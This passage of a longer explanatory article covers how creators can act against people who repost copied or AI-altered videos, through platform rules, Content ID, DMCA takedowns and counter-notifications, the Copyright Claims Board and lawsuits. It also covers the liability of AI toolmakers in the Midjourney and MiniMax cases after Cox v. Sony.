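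In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began testing facial recognition to detect scam ads and fake accounts that use celebrities' faces. In 2025 it introduced a tool that searches for reposted copies of Facebook creators' short videos. Neither was designed to find a cloned voice over new pictures, so the narrator would have to rely on Meta's reporting forms too.

### Copy B's narrator

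The narrator should start with YouTube's privacy form, which is free. He has to file it himself, because YouTube normally accepts these complaints only from the person affected or a legal representative. The filmmaker can help by confirming that he narrated her documentary and sending him the original recordings.

The reviewer probably won't know his voice, so he should make the two recordings easy to compare. He could list the times at which particular words occur in both videos and include any comments from viewers who recognized him. He should also point out that the imitation is realistic and isn't a parody. If the uploader labeled the voice as AI-generated, viewers are less likely to be deceived, but the label doesn't mean that he consented.

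A lawsuit makes sense only if more money than usual is at stake. Suppose the narrator would have charged $500, and Copy B had 100,000 views and earned the estimated $5 to $14 per 1,000. Even if a court awarded him his fee and all the advertising revenue, he would get only $1,000 to $1,900, which a lawyer's bill could easily exceed. The calculation would change if the uploader had used his voice in dozens of videos or in an advertisement, or if clients had stopped hiring him because a clone was available.

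Even a successful complaint may not get rid of Copy B for good. The uploader could replace the cloned voice with a stock synthetic one in a few minutes and repost the video. The narrator would then have no grounds for a complaint, and only the filmmaker could object to the paraphrased script.

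## How to act against the person who posted the copy

A creator who can show that someone copied her work has six main ways to act against the uploader. Four involve dealing only with the uploader or the platform. The other two are a claim before the Copyright Claims Board (a small-claims tribunal inside the U.S. Copyright Office) and a federal lawsuit, either of which can make the uploader pay damages.

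| Route | Who can use it | Cost to start | Effect on the video | Money for the creator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the uploader | Anyone | None | Whatever the two agree | Whatever the two agree |
| Report of a rule violation | Anyone | None | Often stays up without ads | None |
| Content ID claim | Approved rights holders and their distributors | None, or a share of revenue | Stays up or goes dark, as the claimant prefers | Ad revenue |
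| Takedown notice | The rights holder or an agent | None | Comes down | None |
| Copyright Claims Board | An owner who has applied for registration | About $100 | Comes down if the uploader agrees | Up to $30,000 |
| Federal lawsuit | An owner who has registered, for US works | About $400, plus lawyers | Comes down if the court orders it | Losses and profits, or up to $150,000 per work |

### Asking the uploader

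Messaging the poster is the cheapest option, and it can get the creator things that platform forms don't offer, such as a credit or a share of past earnings. She should save the evidence before writing, and say plainly in the message that she hasn't given permission, because the poster might later claim that a friendly request for credit was a license.

During the pandemic, the writer and musician Samantha Shokin recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko". She later heard her own voice in a dance track with more than 4 million views, according to *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026). DJs had bought her recording in a sample pack from Loopmasters. When she contacted the company, it apologized and gave her royalties on the pack.

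An anonymous channel has less reason to answer than Loopmasters, which had customers and a reputation to protect. Waiting for a reply also uses up some of the three years that US law gives a copyright owner to sue.

### Reporting a violation of the platform's rules

YouTube's rules on which channels can earn money cover some copying that copyright law allows. Its rule on reused content applies to channels that take material from YouTube or elsewhere without adding significant commentary, changes, or educational or entertainment value. YouTube says the rule isn't based on copyright, permission or fair use, so a channel can lose its ads over videos it had permission to post.

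The rule allows critical reviews that use clips, reaction videos with commentary, and film scenes with rewritten dialogue. It doesn't allow downloaded videos without substantive changes, songs altered only in pitch or speed, or videos consisting only of other people's text read aloud. The last example describes what The World News did with McGibbon's newspaper article.

A separate rule covers mass production. In July 2025 YouTube renamed it from "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content", and in July 2026 it divided the guidance into three categories. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) explains that only the wording changed:

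- Generic or repetitive content looks as if it came from a template.
- Unsatisfying or off-putting content includes videos that mimic existing formats or stories until they feel interchangeable.
- AI personas may not pose as human experts on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics.

According to Stuff (2026), YouTube's trust and safety chief, Matt Halprin, also counts a video as repetitive if it copies a tutorial already prominent on the platform. Read literally, that could include a video that takes only facts and a format, which copyright does not protect. But YouTube's reviewers judge whole channels, looking at the main theme, the newest and most-viewed videos, and the videos that account for most of the watch time. YouTube would probably not penalize the uploader for one imitation on an otherwise original channel.

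Facebook and TikTok have similar rules. In July 2025, Meta announced that Facebook accounts that repeatedly repost other people's videos, photos or text would temporarily lose monetization, and that all their posts would reach fewer people. Meta exempted people who add their own commentary or join a trend. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays only for original videos longer than a minute, and TikTok keeps unoriginal videos out of its main recommendation feed.

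Unlike removal, losing monetization leaves the video online, where it can keep drawing viewers away from the original. YouTube may withhold the channel's earnings or refund advertisers, but the copied creator receives none of the lost revenue. Losing monetization can hurt a channel that depends on ads, such as one that posts long history videos. It matters much less to someone who posts a "Storm" imitation to gain followers.

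Few platforms have AI rules that deal with ownership. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) drew 431 relevant passages from 2,518 web pages, collected from 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds of the platforms explicitly described how they govern AI-generated content. Most of those focused on applying their existing content rules to it and labeling it. Fewer platforms addressed ownership and monetization, and those were mainly platforms for creative work and knowledge-sharing.

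The study describes platforms' written policies, not their enforcement, and it predates YouTube's last two revisions. Still, it suggests that on most platforms a creator who has been copied will have to rely on the ordinary copyright process.

### Claiming the video through Content ID

When Content ID matches an upload to a rights holder's file, YouTube applies the policy the rights holder chose in advance. The rights holder can choose to block the video, track its viewing figures or collect its advertising revenue. A Content ID claim doesn't put a strike on the uploader's channel.

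Most creators can't use Content ID directly because YouTube requires exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that other users frequently upload. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that 7,626 rights holders had access that year and 4,454 used it. They made an average of about 560,000 claims each. The owner of a single documentary could instead go through a distributor that has access, usually in exchange for a share of the revenue. She would have to keep any archive clips she licensed non-exclusively out of Content ID, or she might claim other filmmakers' lawful use of the same clips.

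YouTube's Copyright Match Tool is easier to get, because it is open to anyone who has submitted a valid removal request through YouTube's web form. It scans uploads for matches to the video in that request, and the creator decides what to do about each match. In 2025, 173,338 rights holders used the tool.

An uploader can contest a Content ID claim in stages. If he does nothing for five days, YouTube releases any held revenue to the claimant. If he disputes the claim within those five days, YouTube holds all the revenue, as YouTube's *Monetisation during Content ID disputes* explains. If he disputes it later, YouTube holds only what the video earns from then on.

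The claimant has 30 days to respond to the dispute, or her claim expires. If she rejects the dispute, the uploader may be able to appeal, and she then has 7 days to respond. To continue, she has to send a formal removal request, and the uploader can respond with a counter-notification. She then has 10 business days (about 14 calendar days) to show that she has taken legal action. If she uses all the time allowed and he replies immediately each time, the process takes about 51 days.

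Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims in 2025, or 0.51% of the total, and won about 67% of those disputes, or some 8.7 million. The overall error rate can't be inferred from these disputes, because people are more likely to contest bad claims. Undisputed claims may also be wrong, since some uploaders don't know they can object and others fear that a dispute will lead to a takedown and a strike.

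Rights holders chose to take the revenue in more than 90% of claims. That makes sense for a record label whose song plays behind a wedding video, but less so for the documentary maker, because a copy of her film competes with the original. At the estimated $5 to $14 per 1,000 views, a copy with 100,000 views would bring her $500 to $1,400, but she might lose much of that amount because fewer people watch the original.

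### The fake-trailer channels

Two YouTube channels, Screen Culture and KH Studio, made trailers for upcoming films such as *Superman* and *Jurassic World: Rebirth* by mixing clips from the studios' real trailers with AI-generated scenes. Together, the channels had more than 2 million subscribers and more than a billion views. Viewers often mistook such trailers for real ones. PetaPixel's *YouTube Takes Action Against Fake AI-Generated Movie Trailers* (2025) notes that an AI trailer for *Superman* fooled French national television.

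In March 2025 the trade publication Deadline revealed that several studios had been profiting from the channels. Tubefilter's *Hollywood studios were claiming AdSense revenue from YouTube’s deluge of AI slop* (2025) reports that Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount and Sony could have had the trailers taken down but left them up and took the advertising revenue. None of the studios would explain this decision to Deadline.

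The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected, saying that it expected studios to enforce their rights against AI misappropriation and that making money from unauthorized uses was "a race to the bottom". Its members had good reason to complain, because the trailers used actors' faces, but Content ID lets whoever owns the footage choose between blocking a video and profiting from it. Actors have no say in that choice and no automatic share of the money.

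The studios chose to collect the ad revenue from the fake trailers instead of blocking them, the same choice rights holders make in nine out of ten Content ID claims. A popular fake trailer may also have given their films some free publicity. But the arrangement weakened the usual argument for copyright enforcement, that it stops people from passing off copies as the real thing. It also gave the studios a financial interest in videos that misled their own customers.

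Two days after Deadline's report, YouTube removed both channels from its Partner Program, so their videos stopped earning money. KH Studio began describing some of its videos as "concept trailers" instead of "first trailers". The channels made enough changes for YouTube to readmit them, but the improvement didn't last.

In December 2025 YouTube terminated both channels. Its spokesperson Jack Malon told TheWrap that once they were earning money again, "they reverted to clear violations of our spam and misleading metadata policies" (TheWrap's *YouTube Terminates 2 Channels Over Fake AI Movie Trailers*).

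So copyright was not the stated reason, just as it wasn't when YouTube removed The World News. YouTube's spam policy bans titles and thumbnails that maliciously mislead people about what a video contains. A fake "first trailer" may well break that rule, but Copy A probably doesn't, because it is a documentary about the subject given in its title.

### Takedown notices and counter-notifications

A takedown notice is the standard remedy for a creator without Content ID. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, a platform can avoid paying damages for what its users post if it meets several conditions, including promptly removing material after receiving a proper notice. The notice works even if the uploader is anonymous or lives abroad, because it goes to the platform.

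The sender of a takedown notice has to identify the work, link to the copies, and provide contact details and a signature. She must state that the information is accurate and that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized. She must also swear, under penalty of perjury, that she owns the work or acts for the owner. One notice can list many videos, which makes it more practical than litigation against a trend like the "Storm" imitations. But the sender has to consider fair use for each video, and the conclusion may differ between videos of dancing dogs and videos of Elon Musk.

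On YouTube, a valid removal request also puts a copyright strike on the uploader's channel. An uploader with three active strikes can lose the channel. A strike expires after 90 days if the uploader completes a short course called Copyright School.

An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can file a counter-notification. YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* says it must include the uploader's full legal name, physical address and phone number, and an explanation of the mistake, which can be that the video was fair use. The uploader must also consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court and swear, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake or misidentification.

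The person who posted the copy states under penalty of perjury that he believes the removal was wrong, while the creator's perjury statement covers only her authority over the work.

YouTube forwards a valid counter-notification to the claimant, including the uploader's personal details unless a lawyer filed it on the uploader's behalf. This often helps the creator, because someone who makes a living from disguised copies of other people's films is unlikely to reveal his name and address. But it also puts pressure on honest uploaders. An anonymous parodist, for example, may give up a lawful video rather than reveal her address to an angry claimant.

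The claimant then has 10 US business days, normally two weeks, from receiving the notice to show that she has taken legal action. YouTube accepts a lawsuit that asks a court to stop the infringement, but not one that asks only for damages. If the uploader is based in the United States, YouTube also accepts a claim before the Copyright Claims Board. Without such evidence, YouTube puts the video back.

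In 2025, 10,698 disputed Content ID claims reached the stage where the rights holder had to sue or give up, and fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit. Presumably some of these claims were weak and others weren't worth a lawyer's fee. An uploader who gives his name and persists will usually get his video back, provided YouTube accepts his counter-notification.

### How Shokin lost her own recording

Shokin had posted "Bre Petrunko" on YouTube, where it gained about 125,000 views in four years. In October 2026 she found that it was gone. A company called Media Nov Records had claimed the copyright, and YouTube had removed the video and put a strike on her channel.

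Media Nov calls itself a music distributor. It told 404 Media that it runs 500 YouTube channels, and the ones the publication examined had AI-generated pictures over repetitive electronic music. On its website, the company advertises automated takedowns and "AI-powered content recognition". It also says there that it dates from 1996, but the Irish company register shows that it was incorporated in October 2025, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026).

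Shokin had the original recording and a distributor who could vouch for it, so she expected an easy correction. But YouTube rejected both of her counter-notifications. In the second rejection, it said it was "unclear to us whether you have a valid reason" for filing one and told her to contact the copyright holder, meaning Media Nov. Media Nov didn't answer emails from her or from Loopmasters, and later said the emails had gone to its spam folder.

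Because YouTube never accepted her counter-notifications, the 10-day deadline never started, and Media Nov didn't have to sue or prove anything. YouTube forwards a counter-notification only if the uploader clearly explains her right to use the content. The DMCA doesn't require an explanation, only a sworn statement that she believes the removal was a mistake. YouTube's extra check can filter out hopeless arguments, such as "I gave credit", but here it blocked an uploader with a strong argument.

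Alfred Steiner, a copyright lawyer, told 404 Media that many platforms restore a video when the uploader says she has the rights, because this carries no risk for them. He is largely right if the counter-notification is valid and the platform follows the legal timetable, because the law then protects the platform from liability to either side.

Nothing changed until 404 Media contacted Media Nov. The company said it would investigate and asked Shokin for her audio files and other proof of ownership. Minutes later, it withdrew its takedown request. TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) reports that the company explained the video had "not generated revenue or received views". YouTube restored the video about a day later.

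Media Nov said it wasn't giving up any rights and intended to take legal action. It also mentioned Philip Koutev, a Bulgarian composer who popularized an arrangement of the song in 1963. Anyone can sing a traditional song, but a modern arrangement can have its own copyright, separate from the copyright in any recording. If Shokin sang Koutev's arrangement, its owner might have a claim against her. But Media Nov didn't say which work in its catalog had matched her recording, and it hasn't shown publicly that it owns any rights in the arrangement.

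### How common false claims are and what they cost

Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, had a similar experience to Shokin's in 2026, when someone filed claims against her YouTube videos over songs that had been in the public domain for more than a century. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) reports that the claims came through Vydia, a distributor with access to Content ID. YouTube limits who can use Content ID, but those limits protect creators less than they appear to if a distributor files claims for people it hasn't checked carefully.

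The public web form is more open to abuse. In 2025, YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the removal requests filed through it to be likely false ownership claims, over ten times the rate for its other copyright tools. That figure includes only the claims they noticed. Uploaders filed a little over 267,000 counter-notifications against web-form removals, about 9.9% of the total.

Someone who knowingly makes a false statement in a takedown notice or a counter-notification can owe damages and legal fees, but it is hard to prove that they knew it was false. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove Stephanie Lenz's 29-second clip of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that a sender has to consider fair use before demanding removal, but that a sincere belief that the use isn't fair is enough, even if it is wrong.

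Clear fraud is easier to punish. In 2019 YouTube sued Christopher Brady, accusing him of sending false notices against *Minecraft* creators and demanding money to withdraw them. He settled by paying $25,000 and apologizing. Automated claims fall between these two cases, because a company that never looks at a video can say it didn't know the claim was false.

A person in Shokin's position should treat the explanation in the counter-notification as the most important part. "This is my own performance, which I recorded myself, of a traditional song" gives a reviewer more information than a general statement that the claim is wrong. YouTube lets people submit a corrected version after a rejection. Few people can count on a reporter's interest as a remedy.

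### Why registration matters before anyone copies the film

A creator has to register a US work with the Copyright Office before she can sue over it in federal court. In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that she must wait until the Office has acted on her application, which often takes weeks or months.

This can be a serious problem when a counter-notification arrives, because the creator then has only 10 business days. She can pay for faster handling, which cost $800 under the Office's 2020 fee schedule, compared with $45 or $65 for a basic online application. Or she can file with the Copyright Claims Board, which accepts a claim while an application is pending.

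Registration also determines how much money a creator can recover. A creator who registers in time can ask for statutory damages, which don't require her to prove any loss. A federal court can award between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. It can reduce the award to $200 if the uploader had no reason to know that he was infringing. It can also order him to pay her lawyer.

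The filmmaker can claim statutory damages and legal fees if she registered before the infringement began, or within three months of first publishing the film. Suppose she publishes her documentary on January 10 and Copy A appears on February 1. If she registers on March 30, she can claim both. If she waits until May, she can recover only her provable losses and the uploader's profits from the copying. With 100,000 views, those profits might be no more than $1,400.

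The awards are per work, so a documentary with 200 copied shots qualifies for only one award. Judges choose an amount within the range, so a large maximum doesn't guarantee a large award. An anonymous uploader with no assets in the United States may never pay it.

### The Copyright Claims Board

The Board opened in 2022 to hear copyright disputes too small to justify a federal lawsuit. It works online, doesn't require a lawyer and charges $100 in two payments under its original fee schedule. It can award up to $30,000 in a case. Statutory damages are limited to $15,000 for each work registered in time and $7,500 for each work registered late. This gives creators who registered late an advantage over federal court, where they couldn't get statutory damages.

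The Board can hear claims only against people and companies in the United States, and it can't order an unwilling uploader to stop. Its greatest weakness is that the uploader can opt out within 60 days of receiving the claim, without giving a reason. The creator then has to go to federal court or drop the matter, so an uploader who knows the creator can't afford a lawsuit has a strong reason to opt out. An uploader who ignores the claim can lose by default.

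Uploaders can use the Board as well. It hears claims over knowingly false takedown notices and can declare that a video doesn't infringe.

### Suing in federal court

A lawsuit is the only route that can force an uploader to stop, reveal his files and pay the largest awards. It is also by far the most expensive, and legal fees in a contested case can exceed $100,000. Suing is especially risky when the copy is a reaction video or other remix that is arguably fair use. *Hosseinzadeh v. Klein* began with a takedown notice and a counter-notification, and ended with a ruling that the Kleins' video was fair use.

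The creator also has to find out whom to sue. After sending a takedown notice, she can ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena that requires the platform to identify the uploader. The platform can give only the information it has, which may be a false name and a disposable email address. A counter-notification from the uploader is more useful because it includes a sworn statement and an address for legal papers.

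A lawsuit is most realistic when the uploader is a business with money, the creator registered the video on time and the copying is obvious. A large channel that copied dozens of a creator's videos could owe a separate award for each one that was registered. At the minimum of $750 each, forty registered videos would come to $30,000, and a judge could award much more for deliberate copying.

### Choosing a remedy for Copies A, B and C

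For Copy A, which almost certainly infringes, the creator should send a takedown notice. Before sending it, she should apply for copyright registration if she hasn't already, so that she can go to the Copyright Claims Board if a US-based uploader files a counter-notification. If an uploader abroad files one, she would need a registration and a federal lawsuit to keep the video down. The uploader probably won't file a counter-notification, since he would have to give his real name and swear that the removal was a mistake.

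She might add a claim for damages if the uploader is in the United States and Copy A has earned significant money. If it has only a few hundred views, removal is enough. Once YouTube has approved the notice, the Copyright Match Tool may find simple reuploads of her documentary, though it could miss another version with a new presenter.

Copy B calls for more caution. The narrator can file a likeness complaint, which doesn't depend on the script. The creator can meanwhile ask the uploader to take the video down or credit her, and report the channel if most of its videos paraphrase other people's work. YouTube's rule against reading out other people's text may not cover a paraphrase, but the broader ban on reused content might.

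A takedown notice over the script makes sense only if she honestly believes that the copied jokes and comparisons amount to infringement. Before sending it, she should decide whether she would go to the Board or to court over them. If she wouldn't, the uploader can get Copy B back online within about two weeks by sending a counter-notification, and will then know that she isn't going to sue.

She shouldn't send a takedown notice over Copy C. Its maker took only facts and a style, and she could be liable if she knowingly claimed otherwise in a notice. She can ask for a credit, which may send her some viewers, or point out publicly that her film came first. Beyond that, she probably shouldn't spend more time on it.

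## When the maker of the AI tool is liable

A toolmaker is usually easier to find than an anonymous uploader, and it has more money. US copyright law gives a rights holder three possible claims against a toolmaker. It may be directly liable for making an unlawful copy when its model produced one. It may be secondarily liable for its users' copying. Or it may have broken the law earlier, when it obtained works and trained a model on them. A toolmaker can lose on one claim and win on the others.

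### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in federal court in Los Angeles on June 11, 2025. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) calls it the first case by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit that September, and the court has combined the two.

Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) against Midjourney consists largely of pictures. A simple request for Darth Vader or the Minions in some setting produced a polished, downloadable image of them. One prompt was just "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". The studios call the service "a virtual vending machine" for their characters, and say that Midjourney earned $300 million in 2024 and used the characters in its marketing.

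Midjourney already blocked some violent and nude images. The studios argue that it could block their characters in the same way, either by rejecting requests for them or by checking the outputs. They say they asked for this before suing, and that Midjourney instead released a new version that drew the characters even better.

Midjourney replied to Disney and Universal's lawsuit in August 2025. According to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025), it compared training to the way people learn to draw, by absorbing patterns and techniques through practice. It argued that training is fair use and that its users are responsible for any infringement. It also noted that dozens of its subscribers have Disney or Universal email addresses. According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, Midjourney also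 says it can't police tens of millions of users and relies on copyright owners to send notices.

The comparison with art students helps Midjourney defend its training but not its outputs. A person who learned to draw by studying *Star Wars* and then sold pictures of Darth Vader without a license would probably infringe copyright too.

Most creators couldn't bring a case like this one. The studios can show infringement with a single picture of a famous character such as Darth Vader, but the documentary maker has no character that recognizable, and a model is unlikely to have memorized her film.

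The damages may also be smaller than the number of images suggests, because statutory damages depend on the number of works copied. If the studios' lists included 150 works, the maximum for deliberate infringement would be $22.5 million, or 7.5% of the revenue they attribute to Midjourney for 2024. The studios could claim Midjourney's profits instead, but an order to stop generating the characters would probably matter more to both sides.

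### Who makes the copy?

A direct claim requires the defendant to have done the copying, and with an automated system it isn't obvious who did. In the 1990s a California court considered an internet provider, Netcom, whose system had automatically stored infringing material that a user posted. As National Law Review explains, the court held that Netcom wasn't a direct infringer because its automatic process lacked "some element of volition or causation". In 2008 a New York appeals court applied similar reasoning to a cable company's remote video recorder and said the person who presses the button makes the copy.

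Lawyers call this the volitional-conduct requirement, and toolmakers now rely on it. The AI search company Perplexity used it against *The New York Times*, arguing that a user's query causes any copying and that nobody at the company decides to copy an article. Spencer West's *Is Perplexity’s ‘no volition’ copyright strategy a clever legal shield* notes that courts had not yet evaluated this theory for such a product.

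The toolmakers' argument has some force. Midjourney's software handles a request for Darth Vader the same way as a request for a teapot, and only the user knows whether the picture is for a parody, a private joke or a T-shirt. Similarly, a shop with a self-service photocopier doesn't infringe copyright every time a customer copies a book.

But a copy shop's customer brings the book to be copied, while a Midjourney user types two words and the model supplies the helmet, the cape and the lighting. The legal scholar Pager argues that an AI system should be directly liable when it produces an infringing copy from works its maker chose to collect. On this view, the maker acted deliberately by assembling the collection and making it available for users to copy.

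Copyhype's *Pressing the reset button on volitional conduct* (2026) objects to the volitional conduct requirement itself, arguing that at best it duplicates the ordinary legal question of what caused the copying, and at worst it reduces that question to who pressed a button. Goranin, in *A Deep Look at Copyright’s Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, defends the requirement as a useful part of the analysis that can't settle a case alone. He proposes a jury instruction and considers how a developer's precautions might affect that analysis.

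Pager's approach seems better suited to Midjourney's pictures of Darth Vader, but it wouldn't apply to the maker of the tool used for Copy A. The uploader supplied the documentary, so the tool was much closer to a photocopier. The Shanghai face-swap company was in a different position because its own app offered users the videos they altered.

A rights holder can also claim that the model is itself a copy, as artists did against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024), the judge let the claim proceed, holding that a work might be present in the model as "algorithmic or mathematical representations". If the artists can prove this, anyone who distributes the model may be distributing copies of their pictures. Experiments in extracting training works from models support the theory for some works that were heavily duplicated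 in the training data, but not for most of a training set.

### What *Cox v. Sony* decided

The maker of an AI tool may share responsibility even if only its users copy. A March 2026 Supreme Court decision about file sharing made that responsibility harder to prove.

In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-strike policy. In two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

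The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that for more than 50 years lower courts had held people liable for contributory infringement if they knew about someone else's infringement and materially contributed to it. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion instead requires the provider of a service to intend that people use it to infringe. A rights holder can show that intent in only two ways:

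1. The provider induced infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts.
2. The provider tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Both come from older cases. In 1911 the Court held a film company liable for unauthorized showings of its *Ben Hur* film because it had advertised the film for that purpose. In 1984 it ruled for Sony, whose Betamax video recorder people could use lawfully to record a program and watch it later. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, whose file-sharing software also had lawful uses, because the company had promoted it for infringement.

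Cox knew that some of its subscribers infringed, but the Court held that this knowledge wasn't enough to make Cox liable. The company had neither encouraged them to infringe nor sold a service good only for infringing.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far and would have kept other forms of liability, such as aiding and abetting. Ochoa makes the related criticism that the majority treated service providers the same as Sony, which sold a recorder and never dealt with the buyer again. A service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and may learn that a particular one is infringing.

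*Cox* didn't change the rules on vicarious liability, which applies to someone who can supervise the infringement and profits directly from it. Vicarious liability can also be hard to prove. A lower court had already rejected the vicarious claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed.

### Why the studios and Midjourney read *Cox* differently

The studios wrote their complaint nine months before *Cox*. At the time, courts in California applied a test described in *17.21 Secondary Liability*, the Ninth Circuit's commentary on jury instructions. The operator of a computer system could be liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available and failed to take "simple measures" to prevent further damage. The studios' allegations of ignored warnings and missing filters fit that test very well, but after *Cox* they probably aren't enough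 on their own.

In July 2026, Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt to reject the studios' contributory infringement claim. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already used the same strategy successfully. Midjourney argues that a provider isn't liable merely because some customers misuse its service, and that the studios haven't described anything it did to encourage infringement.

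The studios replied in August. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports their argument that Midjourney misreads a decision about internet providers, and that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. Midjourney answered that the studios were relying on unreasonable inferences and on other people's conduct. MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026) reports Midjourney's view that the studios had shown no "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement.

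The two sides mostly agree that inducement is still unlawful, so they largely dispute what counts as inducement. Midjourney's "Explore" page could count. Center for Art Law's *Framing the Future* (2025) says that the page displays selected images made by users and that Midjourney uses it to promote the service. Promoting an image generator with pictures of Darth Vader looks more like advertising the *Ben Hur* film than supplying an internet connection. Midjourney could answer that it is showing what customers have made and isn't asking anyone to infringe.

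The studios would have more difficulty showing that Midjourney tailored its service to infringement, because people can use it to make many lawful pictures. But a court may look at one feature rather than the whole product. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors said NVIDIA had given customers scripts that downloaded a dataset containing pirated books. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* explains that the judge let the contributory claim continue in May 2026 because those scripts plausibly had no lawful use, even if the larger software toolkit did. He dismissed the vicarious claim but let the authors try again.

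The same reasoning could apply to video tools. A motion-transfer tool has obvious lawful uses, but a preset that reproduced one copyrighted dance would be harder to defend.

A second post-*Cox* ruling was more favorable to rights holders. In March 2026, a California judge let a photographer's claims continue against Twitter, now X, which he said had ignored more than 100 takedown notices. The judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote, saying that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This is a weak basis for predicting other cases, since Cox had also done very little about most of its notices. Goldman raises the possibility in *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* that courts will stretch the *Cox* test, or the rules on direct and vicarious liability, to make up for the narrower contributory claim.

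Judge Kronstadt hadn't decided Midjourney's motion by mid-October. If he grants it, the studios will lose their contributory claim but can still argue that Midjourney itself copied their works, in training and in its outputs.

### The prompts and the training data

Midjourney also asked for every prompt the studios' lawyers had tried when producing the pictures in their complaints, including those that hadn't yielded a useful image. On June 15, 2026, a magistrate judge refused because the unused prompts would reveal the lawyers' thinking. Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, criticizes this part of the ruling. If the lawyers needed hundreds of attempts to get one image of Darth Vader, that would be evidence of how well Midjourney's safeguards work.

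A statistical sample of prompts would show how often paying customers get these characters, which a lawyer's best examples can't. The judge noted that the case involves tens of millions of subscribers' prompts associated with the studios' works, and the two sides were completing a plan to sample them. If they checked 2,000 prompts and found a protected character in 1,200 of the outputs, the rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

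Midjourney also asked for documents about the studios' own use of AI. It argued that the studios can hardly call its training unfair if they train similar models themselves. The judge did not accept that another company's conduct could excuse Midjourney's, and did not need to decide whether the studios were hypocritical.

The studios have to hand over documents about AI images and videos that feature their characters and are meant for consumers, because those documents are relevant to whether Midjourney harms a market the studios are entering. They don't have to disclose purely internal uses of AI.

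Midjourney challenged that limit, arguing that the studios could now choose only the documents that support their claims of harm (Сизов, 2026, *Midjourney*). It said that if the studios train models on unlicensed work to make storyboards, that would show the practice is customary in the industry. The studios' lawyer, David Singer, had called the request a fishing expedition. He also said the studios want Midjourney to stop copying their films and shows, not to shut down.

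The studios got much broader access to Midjourney's files. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order of September 29, 2026, based on an agreement between the two sides. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. The copy must include captions and other data. A named person must swear that Midjourney left nothing out, and the studios can question that person under oath.

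The order should let the studios' experts establish which films Midjourney used, how many frames it took from each and what captions went with them, which an outsider can only guess from outputs. It doesn't decide whether the training was lawful. Few individual creators could pay for such an expert examination, even with the two sides splitting the transfer and storage costs as they do here.

### MiniMax and Seedance 2.0

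The studios have a stronger inducement claim against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued it in September 2025. MiniMax marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", and the studios say it put their characters in its advertisements and paid Instagram users to do the same. According to Offit Kurman, the studios also accuse it of sponsoring tutorials on making videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park".

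MiniMax's Singapore affiliate, Nanonoble, argued that US copyright law doesn't apply to training in other countries and that *Cox* ruled out the contributory claim. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026), it also argued that Disney had generated 52 of the disputed videos itself and that a copyright owner can't infringe its own copyright.

Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. rejected the motions to dismiss on May 22, 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the lawyers' sample videos made it plausible that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted". The advertising was enough to support an inducement claim. The judge also found a sufficient connection to the United States, partly because of an application to register the MiniMax trademark there.

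All the main claims can therefore continue, but the studios still have to prove them. The location of the training could matter a great deal, because if MiniMax shows that it did all the copying for training in China, the studios may have to rely on what Hailuo delivers to American users.

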